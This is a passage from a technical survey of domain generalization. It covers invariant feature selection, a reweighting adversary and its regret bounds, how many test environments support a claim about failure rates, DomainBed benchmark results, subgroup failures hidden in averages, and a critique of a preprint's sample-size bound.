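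The next case concerns decision trees, which classify by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. For a tree with $s$ leaves and $n$ binary inputs, the fastest known general algorithm takes $n^{O(\log s)}$ steps. Garg and colleagues assume that all the examples in an environment end at the same leaf of the unknown tree. For each environment with label 1, their algorithm lists every input value that all its examples share, and it labels a new case 1 if the case matches one of these lists completely. With $E$ environments of $m$ examples each, the expected error is below

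$$\frac sE+\frac{2n}{m}.$$

For 20 leaves, 50 inputs, 1,000 environments and 10,000 examples per environment, that is 3%. The assumption is severe because it requires every example in an environment to have the same label.

The third algorithm keeps the features whose correlation with the label is at least $\beta$ in absolute value in every training environment. Garg and colleagues assume that some set of features determines the label without error, has the same distribution in every environment, and contains only features with correlations above $1.1\beta$. They also assume that every other feature has a correlation below $0.9\beta$ in more than a tenth of environments. If the correlations are estimated well, the chance that a given one of these other features is kept after $E$ environments is at most $0.9^E$, so 110 environments are enough to remove a thousand of them with probability 99%.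 The required number of environments grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption about the other features, and the coloured digits violate it. Colour's correlation with the label is 0.6 and 0.8 in the training environments and $-0.8$ in the test environment. All three are larger in absolute value than digit shape's correlation of 0.5, so any cut-off that keeps shape also keeps colour. The algorithm detects features that sometimes become uninformative, but it misses those that, like colour, remain informative and change direction.

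In a 2020 experiment, Garg and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish students' web pages from faculty pages at four universities, then tested them on pages from 100 others. One of the most predictive words was "19", because the files recorded the time of download and some universities' student pages had been saved at 7 p.m. The correlation between "19" and the type of page varied between universities, so a feature-selection algorithm that penalises such variation could detect the problem. This algorithm generally led to lower error than selecting features by overall correlation.

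### An adversary that mixes the training environments

For an adversary, everything depends on which environments it may choose. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, study adversaries that reweight the training environments. Write $f_e(\beta)$ for the average loss in environment $e$ of a predictor with parameters $\beta$. The adversary chooses weights $\lambda_e$ that add up to 1, and the predictor's loss is

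$$f(\beta)=\sum_{e}\lambda_e f_e(\beta).$$

If the weights cannot be negative, the new environment is a mixture of the old ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this interpolation. For extrapolation, they allow weights as low as $-a$ for some $a>0$, as proposed in the paper that introduced REx.

The background classifier has 5% error in one photograph collection and 30% in the other. Under any mixture of the two, its error stays between these values. With weights of $1+a$ on the second collection and $-a$ on the first, the error is $0.3+0.25a$. This is 55% at $a=1$ and 100% at $a=2.8$, which matches the farm where every animal stands on the wrong ground. At $a=3$ it would be 105%, which no real environment can produce. A classifier with the same error in both collections keeps that error for every $a$.

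In a single round, the worst mixture is always one of the training environments, because an average cannot exceed its largest member. Protecting against mixtures therefore means minimising the largest training loss. If weights can be negative, the worst case still comes from a finite list of combinations, each of which gives all the positive weight to one environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that this makes it hard to express why extrapolation should be harder than handling mixtures, so they extended the game beyond one round.

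In each of $T$ rounds, the player chooses $\hat\beta_t$, the adversary chooses weights, and the player suffers the resulting loss $f_t(\hat\beta_t)$. The player's regret compares the total with that of the best fixed predictor in hindsight:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(\hat\beta_t)-\min_\beta\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(\beta).$$

Sublinear regret grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per round goes to zero. The theorems assume that the player knows every $f_e$ exactly, that the parameters form a convex set, and that each $f_e$ is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

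For mixtures, ERM is optimal up to a constant factor. In this game ERM means playing the predictor with the lowest total loss over all the rounds so far. Its regret is at most of order $\log T$, and Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that no strategy can guarantee less than

$$\frac{g^2\sigma_{\min}}{16\,\sigma_{\max}^2}\log T,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ bound the curvature, and $g$ is the steepest slope that the adversary can force wherever the player stands. The number of environments does not appear. What matters is how far apart their best predictors are, and $g$ is zero if one predictor is best in all of them.

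If two environments have losses $(\beta-1)^2$ and $(\beta+1)^2$, then $g$ and both curvatures equal 2, and the worst-case regret after 1,000 rounds is between about 0.9 and 30, or at most 0.03 per round. A learner with low regret does about as well as the best fixed predictor, but that predictor may itself be poor. If the adversary alternates between these two environments, the best fixed choice is $\beta=0$, which has a loss of 1 in every round.

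### Negative weights

Subtracting one convex loss from another can produce a nonconvex function. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret if the adversary sees each of the player's choices before responding. Their two losses are $\beta^2$ and $\beta^4+\beta^2/(2a)$. With $a=1$, the adversary can combine them into $1.5\beta^2-\beta^4$. It plays this combination when the player chooses $\beta$ between $-1$ and 1, and plays $\beta^2$ otherwise.

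The player's loss is then never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever $\beta$ lies outside that range. If $\beta$ is outside the range in at least half the rounds, always choosing 0 would have given zero loss, so the regret is at least $T/2$. Otherwise, always choosing $\beta=2$ would have given a loss of $-10$ in each round where the player was inside the range and 4 in each of the others, so the regret is at least $3T$. A squared error cannot be $-10$ in any actual environment.

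The other theorems weaken the adversary, which must now fix its whole sequence in advance. Even so, achieving sublinear regret is NP-hard. The proof starts from the problem of finding the largest group of points in a network with no links between them. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for each linked pair, let $|V|$ be the number of points, and let the player choose non-negative weights $\beta$ on the points that add up to 1. The two environments have losses

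$$f_1=\frac{\beta^\top(|V|I+A)\beta}{1+a},\qquad f_2=\frac{|V|-1}{a}\,\|\beta\|^2,$$

both strongly convex. In every round the adversary plays

$$(1+a)f_1-af_2=\beta^\top(I+A)\beta.$$

The minimum of this expression is 1 divided by the size of the largest unlinked group, by a theorem from 1965. In a chain of three points, the two ends form that group. Putting weight 1/2 on each end gives a loss of 1/2, whereas putting weight 1/2 on each of two neighbours gives 1. A player whose average regret fell below $1/|V|$ could estimate the size of the largest unlinked group to within a factor of 2, which is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time strategy reaches this level of regret within polynomially many rounds.

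The adversary plays the same loss every time, so the difficulty comes from minimising a single non-convex function, not from unpredictable losses, sampling error, or telling stable features from spurious ones. This difficulty disappears when the combinations stay convex. For linear prediction with squared error and two environments, the loss $1.1f_1-0.1f_2$ is convex unless the second moment of the inputs in some direction is more than 11 times as large in the second environment as in the first. If the possible combinations are all strongly convex, the logarithmic guarantee for ERM applies again.

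In terms of regret alone, extrapolation is only moderately harder. When the adversary fixes its sequence in advance, the lowest regret any strategy can guarantee is of order $\sqrt T$ instead of $\log T$, because negative weights can cancel the curvature that makes $\log T$ possible. Suppose the adversary is left with the losses $\beta$ and $-\beta$, for $\beta$ between $-1$ and 1, and picks between them by coin flips. Every strategy then has an expected total loss of zero, while the best fixed choice in hindsight has an expected total loss of about $-0.8\sqrt T$, because heads and tails rarely come up equally often. A noisy version of ERM, which adds a random linear term before minimising, achieves the $\sqrt T$ rate, but it needs a solver for non-convex problems.

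### Whether reweighting is a good model of extrapolation

So ERM or its noisy variant is optimal in both games, although ERM often fails when the data change. Rosenfeld and colleagues take this mismatch as evidence against the model. They suggest that reweighting may suit shifts in the proportions of known groups but not extrapolation to new environments in general, and leave open what should replace it.

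Their doubt seems justified, because the model gives the adversary too much freedom in one way and too little in another. Negative weights allow "environments" with negative probabilities, and the proof with a loss of $-10$ relies on them. But no weights can produce an input that never occurred in training. If neither photograph collection contains snow, no combination includes a snowy farm, however large $a$ is.

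The game also differs from the usual invariant learning task, in which a predictor must work in a new environment without retraining. Here the player learns the loss function after every round and adjusts. If the background reverses once in 1,000 rounds, ERM can be wrong on every photograph in that round and still have low average regret. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore present regret as a supplement to single-round guarantees, which they consider appropriate where even a small mistake could be fatal.

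## What the bounds allow one to conclude from experiments

If new environments are drawn at random from some source, testing a finished predictor on held-out environments supports a precise conclusion about it, without any assumption about invariance. Researchers usually want to conclude more, for example that a method has found the invariant features or that invariance is not worth pursuing.

### Passing in every test environment

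Let $\gamma$ be the share of environments where a predictor fails, meaning that its error exceeds the limit $\tau$. Dwork and colleagues call this share the domain error. If $k$ test environments are independent draws from the source, the predictor passes in all of them with probability $(1-\gamma)^k$. The 95% upper limit on $\gamma$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$\gamma_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/k}.$$

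| Test environments, all passed | Upper limit on the share of failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A predictor that passes in all 4 random test environments may therefore still fail in about half of the others. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 environments, or 93 if the predictor fails in one of them. More photographs from each environment give a better estimate of the error there but do not increase $k$. This calculation does not use the domain shattering dimension, because the predictor is fixed before the test.

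The calculation is invalid if the test results influenced the choice of predictor. Suppose a team tries 20 predictors, each of which fails in half of all environments, independently of the others. The probability that at least one passes all four tests is 72%. Dividing the 5% error rate by 20 corrects for this and raises the required number of environments from 59 to 117.

Few datasets have enough environments. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts, the tumour data come from 5 hospitals, too few to reserve 59 for testing. The wildlife photographs come from 323 camera traps, which is enough, though traps in the same forest are hardly independent draws.

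The usual image benchmark holds out one environment for testing, trains a model on the rest, and repeats this for each environment. With four environments, this gives four test results, but each is for a different model, and the upper limit for any one model is 95%. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the task refers to only one test environment.

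### Environments of another kind

The limit applies only to environments from the same source as those tested. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a study of X-rays in which many images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. Suppose a classifier that relies on the tube passes at 59 hospitals, all of which supplied images of treated patients. Patients awaiting diagnosis have no tube yet, so the 59 successes place no limit on the classifier's error at a hospital that wants to use it for diagnosis.

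If a fifth of future environments are of this other kind, the limit on the share of failures rises from 5% to $0.8\times0.05+0.2=24\%$, and if all of them are, it rises to 100%. Milder changes in the source raise the limit less. For example, if every type of environment that may appear was already in the source, and none becomes more than twice as common, the share of failures can at most double, so the limit is 10%.

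### Inferring that a method learned the invariant features

Even 59 successes support a conclusion only about a predictor's errors, not about the features it uses. The background classifier in the farm example would probably pass this test too. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) concluded from experiments that representations that do not vary between environments are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for success in new ones. A low invariance penalty does not show that a predictor is stable either, since the unstable two-bit rule of Kamath and colleagues has zero penalty.

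It is easier to show that a model uses some non-invariant feature than to show that it uses only invariant ones. In the coloured-digit task, shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time, so a model with 85% accuracy on new images must be using colour. This test requires knowing the highest accuracy that the invariant features allow, which is rarely known outside synthetic data.

When a method selects variables, fitting a separate regression in each training environment can show that the selected set is consistent with invariance across those environments. Concluding that the same relation will hold in other environments also requires something like the identification condition of Fan and colleagues, which cannot be verified from the data.

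### When ordinary training does as well

The main evidence that invariance methods bring no benefit came from DomainBed, a software suite for comparing methods under equal conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) trained 45,900 networks with nine algorithms on seven image datasets, holding out each environment in turn for testing. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and compared three ways of choosing among them: accuracy on unused images from the training environments, accuracy on each training environment when it was held out, and accuracy on images from the test environment itself. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

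| Basis for choosing settings | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

Whichever way they chose the settings, no algorithm beat ERM's overall average by more than one point. (The published version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* extended the comparison to fourteen algorithms.)

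On the coloured digits, the result depends on how the settings are chosen. When colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, predicting from colour is right on 85% of the unused training images, and predicting from shape is right on at most 75%. Choosing the settings that are most accurate on those images therefore favours colour, even if some of the 20 settings produce a model that ignores it. The last row suggests that some did, but its settings were chosen using labelled images from the test environment, which a real user would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, and they recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to choose its settings.

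The averages for the coloured digits also do not show where the failures occur. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did well when the test environment had the usual colours and badly only when it had the reversed ones. Accuracies of 73%, 73% and 10%, for instance, average 52%. Adding another environment with reversed colours brought the worst accuracy much closer to the median, because the training data then included reversed colours.

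On the other six datasets, IRM was about 1.8 points behind ERM even with settings chosen on the test environment, so IRM as people used it in 2020 gave no advantage there. These results aren't enough to tell why. One possible reason is that several of the datasets have only four environments, which leaves three for training, and the linear threshold then allows at most two spurious dimensions. Training may also have stopped at a poor solution, or ignoring the spurious features may not have helped in those test environments.

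### Whether the shift could reveal a difference

A test environment can reward reliance on a spurious feature. Imagine classifiers that follow the background in a share $q$ of photographs and body shape in the rest. Shape is right 80% of the time everywhere, while the background is right 95% of the time in training and a fraction $b$ of the time in the test environment. The accuracies are

$$\text{training: }0.80+0.15\,q,\qquad\text{test: }0.80+(b-0.80)\,q.$$

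At $b=0.85$, test accuracy rises from 80% to 85% as $q$ goes from 0 to 1. A method that completely ignored the background would therefore score five points lower than a classifier that used only the background. Relying on the background would reduce test accuracy only in environments with $b$ below 0.80.

In many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on new images from the training environments are also more accurate in the test environment. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line, and some have taken it as a sign that harmful spurious features are rare. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that it more likely reflects a fault in the benchmarks. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on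 the line disappears when these conditions hold. It also audits leading datasets, including some from DomainBed and *WILDS*, and finds that most show the pattern.

If they are right, ERM's good results on those datasets are not evidence that ERM avoids spurious features or that avoiding them is pointless. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already noted that the coloured digits are probably the only one of their seven datasets in which the relation between image and label changes. *OoD Bench* (2022) separated benchmarks by two kinds of shift and found that algorithms that did well on one kind had limitations on the other, so an average over both is hard to interpret.

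The result of such an audit, however, depends on which models it compares. Suppose two classifiers both follow the background in 20% of photographs and otherwise use shape rules that are right 70% and 90% of the time. They score 75% and 91% in training, where the background is right 95% of the time, and 57% and 73% in a test environment where it is right only 5% of the time. Both lose 18 points, but the model that was better in training is still better in the test. Accuracy on the line can therefore appear under a severe shift if the models differ in quality but not in how much they rely on the background.

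### Failures hidden in an average

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for harmful shifts inside existing test sets. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then used an optimiser to search for a subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy in the training environments. To avoid fitting quirks of particular models, they found the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlations on another. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about $-0.3$ or lower.

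| Test data | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and $-0.60$ on the subset of 55,000. Both can be true if accuracy on the remaining images rises much faster than accuracy on the subset falls. If accuracy on 77% of the images falls by two points, overall accuracy still rises as long as accuracy on the other 23% rises by more than 6.7 points. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disease of the lining around the lungs) and on those with an enlarged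 area around the heart.

Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often misclassified had a correlation near zero. Small samples or difficult images alone therefore don't explain the negative correlations. But the optimiser chose the subsets with negative correlations for that property, so they show that an adversary could find such groups, but they don't show how often a new environment would resemble one. There may be no hospital whose patients match the X-ray subset.

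### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on images and text from the web makes it harder to say what counts as a new environment. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that web-scale training data cover so many environments that they may already include the test environments. For example, a model trained on much of the web has already seen sketches, which would be new to a model trained only on photographs. Success in an environment does not count towards the 59 if the model has already seen similar data.

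*Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divided the DomainBed test images by how closely the pretrained model already matched each image to the name of its class. Leading methods did extremely well on the closely matched images, sometimes better than a model trained on the test environment itself, but remained weak on the others.

Success after pretraining does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because the pretraining data may well differ between the two worlds that the theorems compare. A learner that has seen many camels on grass has information that the two photograph collections lack. But pretraining adds such information only about relations that its data cover, so success with photographs is no reason to expect the same with, say, a new type of medical scan.

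### Computational hardness as an explanation

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a method can succeed on a few datasets without refuting the theorem of Gu and colleagues.

A failed run is not evidence of computational hardness either, but when there are few enough variables, exhaustive search can show whether the algorithm was at fault. With 25 variables there are about 34 million subsets, which take 34 seconds to test at a million per second. If exhaustive search finds a predictive invariant set, gradient descent failed to find a solution that exists. If it finds none, or several whose predictions differ in new environments, a better algorithm will not help.

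For a neural network, one can instead compare the trained model's value of the training objective with that of a reference predictor. On the coloured digits, the reference can be a network given only greyscale images, which therefore ignores colour. If the trained model's value is worse than the reference's, the optimiser failed. If it is better, the objective ranks the unstable predictor higher, and more computing time would not help. IRMv1 does this in the two-variable example of Arjovsky and colleagues when the penalty weight is below about 41. Zhou and colleagues also recommend estimating environment diversity before attributing a failure to the algorithm, since any method can fail when the environments hardly differ.

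### Enough samples and necessary samples

An upper bound on error shows that some number of samples is enough. It does not show that fewer would fail. The difference is easy to lose, as in a September 2026 preprint, Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, which gives criteria for the number of samples in each environment. Suppose there are $E$ training environments with $N$ examples each. Zheng bounds the average excess error $\epsilon$ of ERM on the training data, compared with the best classifier for each environment, by

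$$\epsilon\le\sqrt{\frac{\chi}{EN}}+\frac{\kappa d}{mN}.$$

Here $\chi$ depends on the confidence level, $d$ is the VC dimension, $m$ reflects how clearly the inputs determine the label, and $\kappa$ is a slowly growing factor. From this Zheng derives the criterion

$$N\ge\frac{\chi}{2\epsilon^2E}+\frac{\kappa d}{\epsilon m}.$$

With the preprint's example values ($\chi=18.4$, $\kappa d=1$, $m=0.2$), four environments and a target of $\epsilon=0.1$, the criterion gives 280 examples per environment. This is too few for the bound to reach the target, because the derivation of the criterion drops a positive term. The bound is 0.146 at $N=280$ and falls to 0.1 only at about $N=556$. So even if the bound is correct, it does not show that 280 examples are enough, and it cannot show that either number is necessary.

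In the same example, the criterion never falls below 50 examples per environment, regardless of the number of environments. This minimum comes from one term of an upper bound, although Zheng interprets it as irreducible. Another bound in the preprint, on the gap between a classifier's training loss and its true loss, depends only on the total $EN$ and would allow one example per environment. Garg and colleagues' argument for low average error also requires only one example per environment, provided enough environments are drawn at random.

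The bound on ERM has a more basic problem. Zheng allows each environment to have its own best classifier. Suppose the label equals a binary input in one environment and its opposite in another, and the inputs have the same distribution in both. Each environment has a perfect classifier, but any single classifier is wrong half the time on average across the two. The excess error therefore stays near 0.5, while the bound goes to zero as $N$ grows. The proof assumes that one classifier fitted to the pooled data has an average training error no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each environment, but its error is at least as high as theirs. The preprint reports no experiments, which Zheng acknowledges as a limitation.

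Showing that a number of samples or environments is necessary requires a proof that every method fails with fewer. Zhou and colleagues prove this for the number of samples needed to recover an invariant subspace, and Dwork and colleagues prove it for the number of environments, each under their own assumptions.

### What a defensible claim states

A claim about new environments should begin by naming the family of environments it covers. "Hospitals" is too broad if all the test images came from treated patients. A narrower description, such as "public hospitals in one country that take digital X-rays before treatment", lets a reader judge whether a new hospital belongs to the family.

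How the researchers obtained the environments matters as much as how many there were. The 59-environment calculation holds only if the environments were drawn at random from the family, without regard to how the predictor performs. Hospitals that volunteer may have better equipment than the rest, and 59 hospitals run by four companies may be closer to four independent draws than to 59. Researchers should also report how they chose the model's settings and whether they had seen any test results by then.

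If the claim relies on invariance, readers need to know how the training environments differed. Zhou and colleagues suggest a simple diagnostic,

$$\hat\gamma=\operatorname{median}_j\Big(\max_e\hat\rho_j^{(e)}-\min_e\hat\rho_j^{(e)}\Big),$$

where $\hat\rho_j^{(e)}$ is the estimated correlation between feature $j$ and the label in environment $e$. A value near zero is a warning, but the median can miss a lot. In their own hardness construction only the added feature changes, so the median would be about zero despite a large shift. The full list of ranges is more informative. For mixed features, one would also want the smallest eigenvalue of the environment-difference matrix, where it can be estimated. For a test environment, the relevant fact is whether the suspected spurious relation weakened enough to do harm. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such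 as a pandemic, that change such relations.

The structural assumption, such as that environments only add shifts to the inputs or that no environment changes how the label arises, needs its own evidence. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable, which is a little too strong, because data can sometimes contradict them, for instance when the equations of Causal Dantzig conflict. But most of the evidence must come from knowing how the data arose. If every hospital confirms the diagnosis with the same laboratory test, that is a reason to think the label means the same thing everywhere. The assumption is doubtful if some hospitals record suspected diagnoses and others record confirmed ones.

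Suppose a team draws 59 hospitals at random from the narrower family above, and a fixed model has an error below 15% at each. The team can say with 95% confidence that the error exceeds 15% at no more than about 5% of the hospitals in that family (ignoring the uncertainty in each measured error). This test does not show that the model uses only stable features, or that it would work in another country.
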